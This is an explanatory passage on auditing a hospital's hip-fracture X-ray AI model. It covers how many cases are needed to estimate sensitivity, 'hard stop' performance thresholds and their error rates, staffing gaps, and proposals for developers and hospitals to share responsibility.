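The main difficulty is collecting enough reliable cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 95% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 73 patients with the disease (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05²). In Adelaide, 14% of emergency hip X-rays showed a fracture, so a hospital there would need to label about 520 X-rays to find 73 fractures. If only 1% of patients had the disease, it would need to label about 7,300. Separate estimates for subgroups would need many more.

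Small hospitals would need much longer to collect these cases. The Royal Adelaide Hospital collected about 500 usable X-rays of fractured hips a year, so a hospital a tenth of that size would need about a year and a half to reach 73. Checking the labels also takes time. The Adelaide team used surgical records, further scans and at least six months of follow-up. Auditing software such as ModelAuditor requires few resources by comparison.

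The hospital has to keep checking the model after installation. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance, called a hard stop, below which staff immediately stop using the model. Staff then don't have to argue about whether to stop while patients are at risk.

A hard stop is less reliable when there are few cases. Suppose a hospital sees 12 hip fractures in three months and will stop using a model that misses three or more. If the model's true sensitivity is 95%, the hospital will stop using it wrongly in about 2% of quarters. If a new scanner lowers the sensitivity to 75%, the rule has only a 61% chance of catching the problem in the first quarter. A hospital with ten times as many fractures could choose a limit that would hardly ever stop the model wrongly and would almost certainly catch the same drop in sensitivity.

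Both calculations assume that staff eventually learn about every missed fracture. In practice, they may have to rely on incident reports and complaints from doctors, which are incomplete. A hospital can also count alarms, which requires no diagnoses. A count would have revealed the invented hospital's wider use of its portable machine, but not a change that added as many false alarms as it removed true ones.

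An audit takes both clinical and computing skills, which medical schools don't usually teach together, so a small hospital may not have a clinician trained to do one. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI systems regularly, but Liu and colleagues report concerns in Australia and the United Kingdom that suitably trained clinicians are rare.

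Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share responsibility, because only the developer can change the model, while the hospital knows its patients and can control how staff use it. They ask hospitals to report errors even when a doctor caught them in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard. Small hospitals could also pool their test cases to reach a useful number sooner. They would still have to check each hospital's results separately, since a good pooled score could hide a failure at a hospital with a different scanner.
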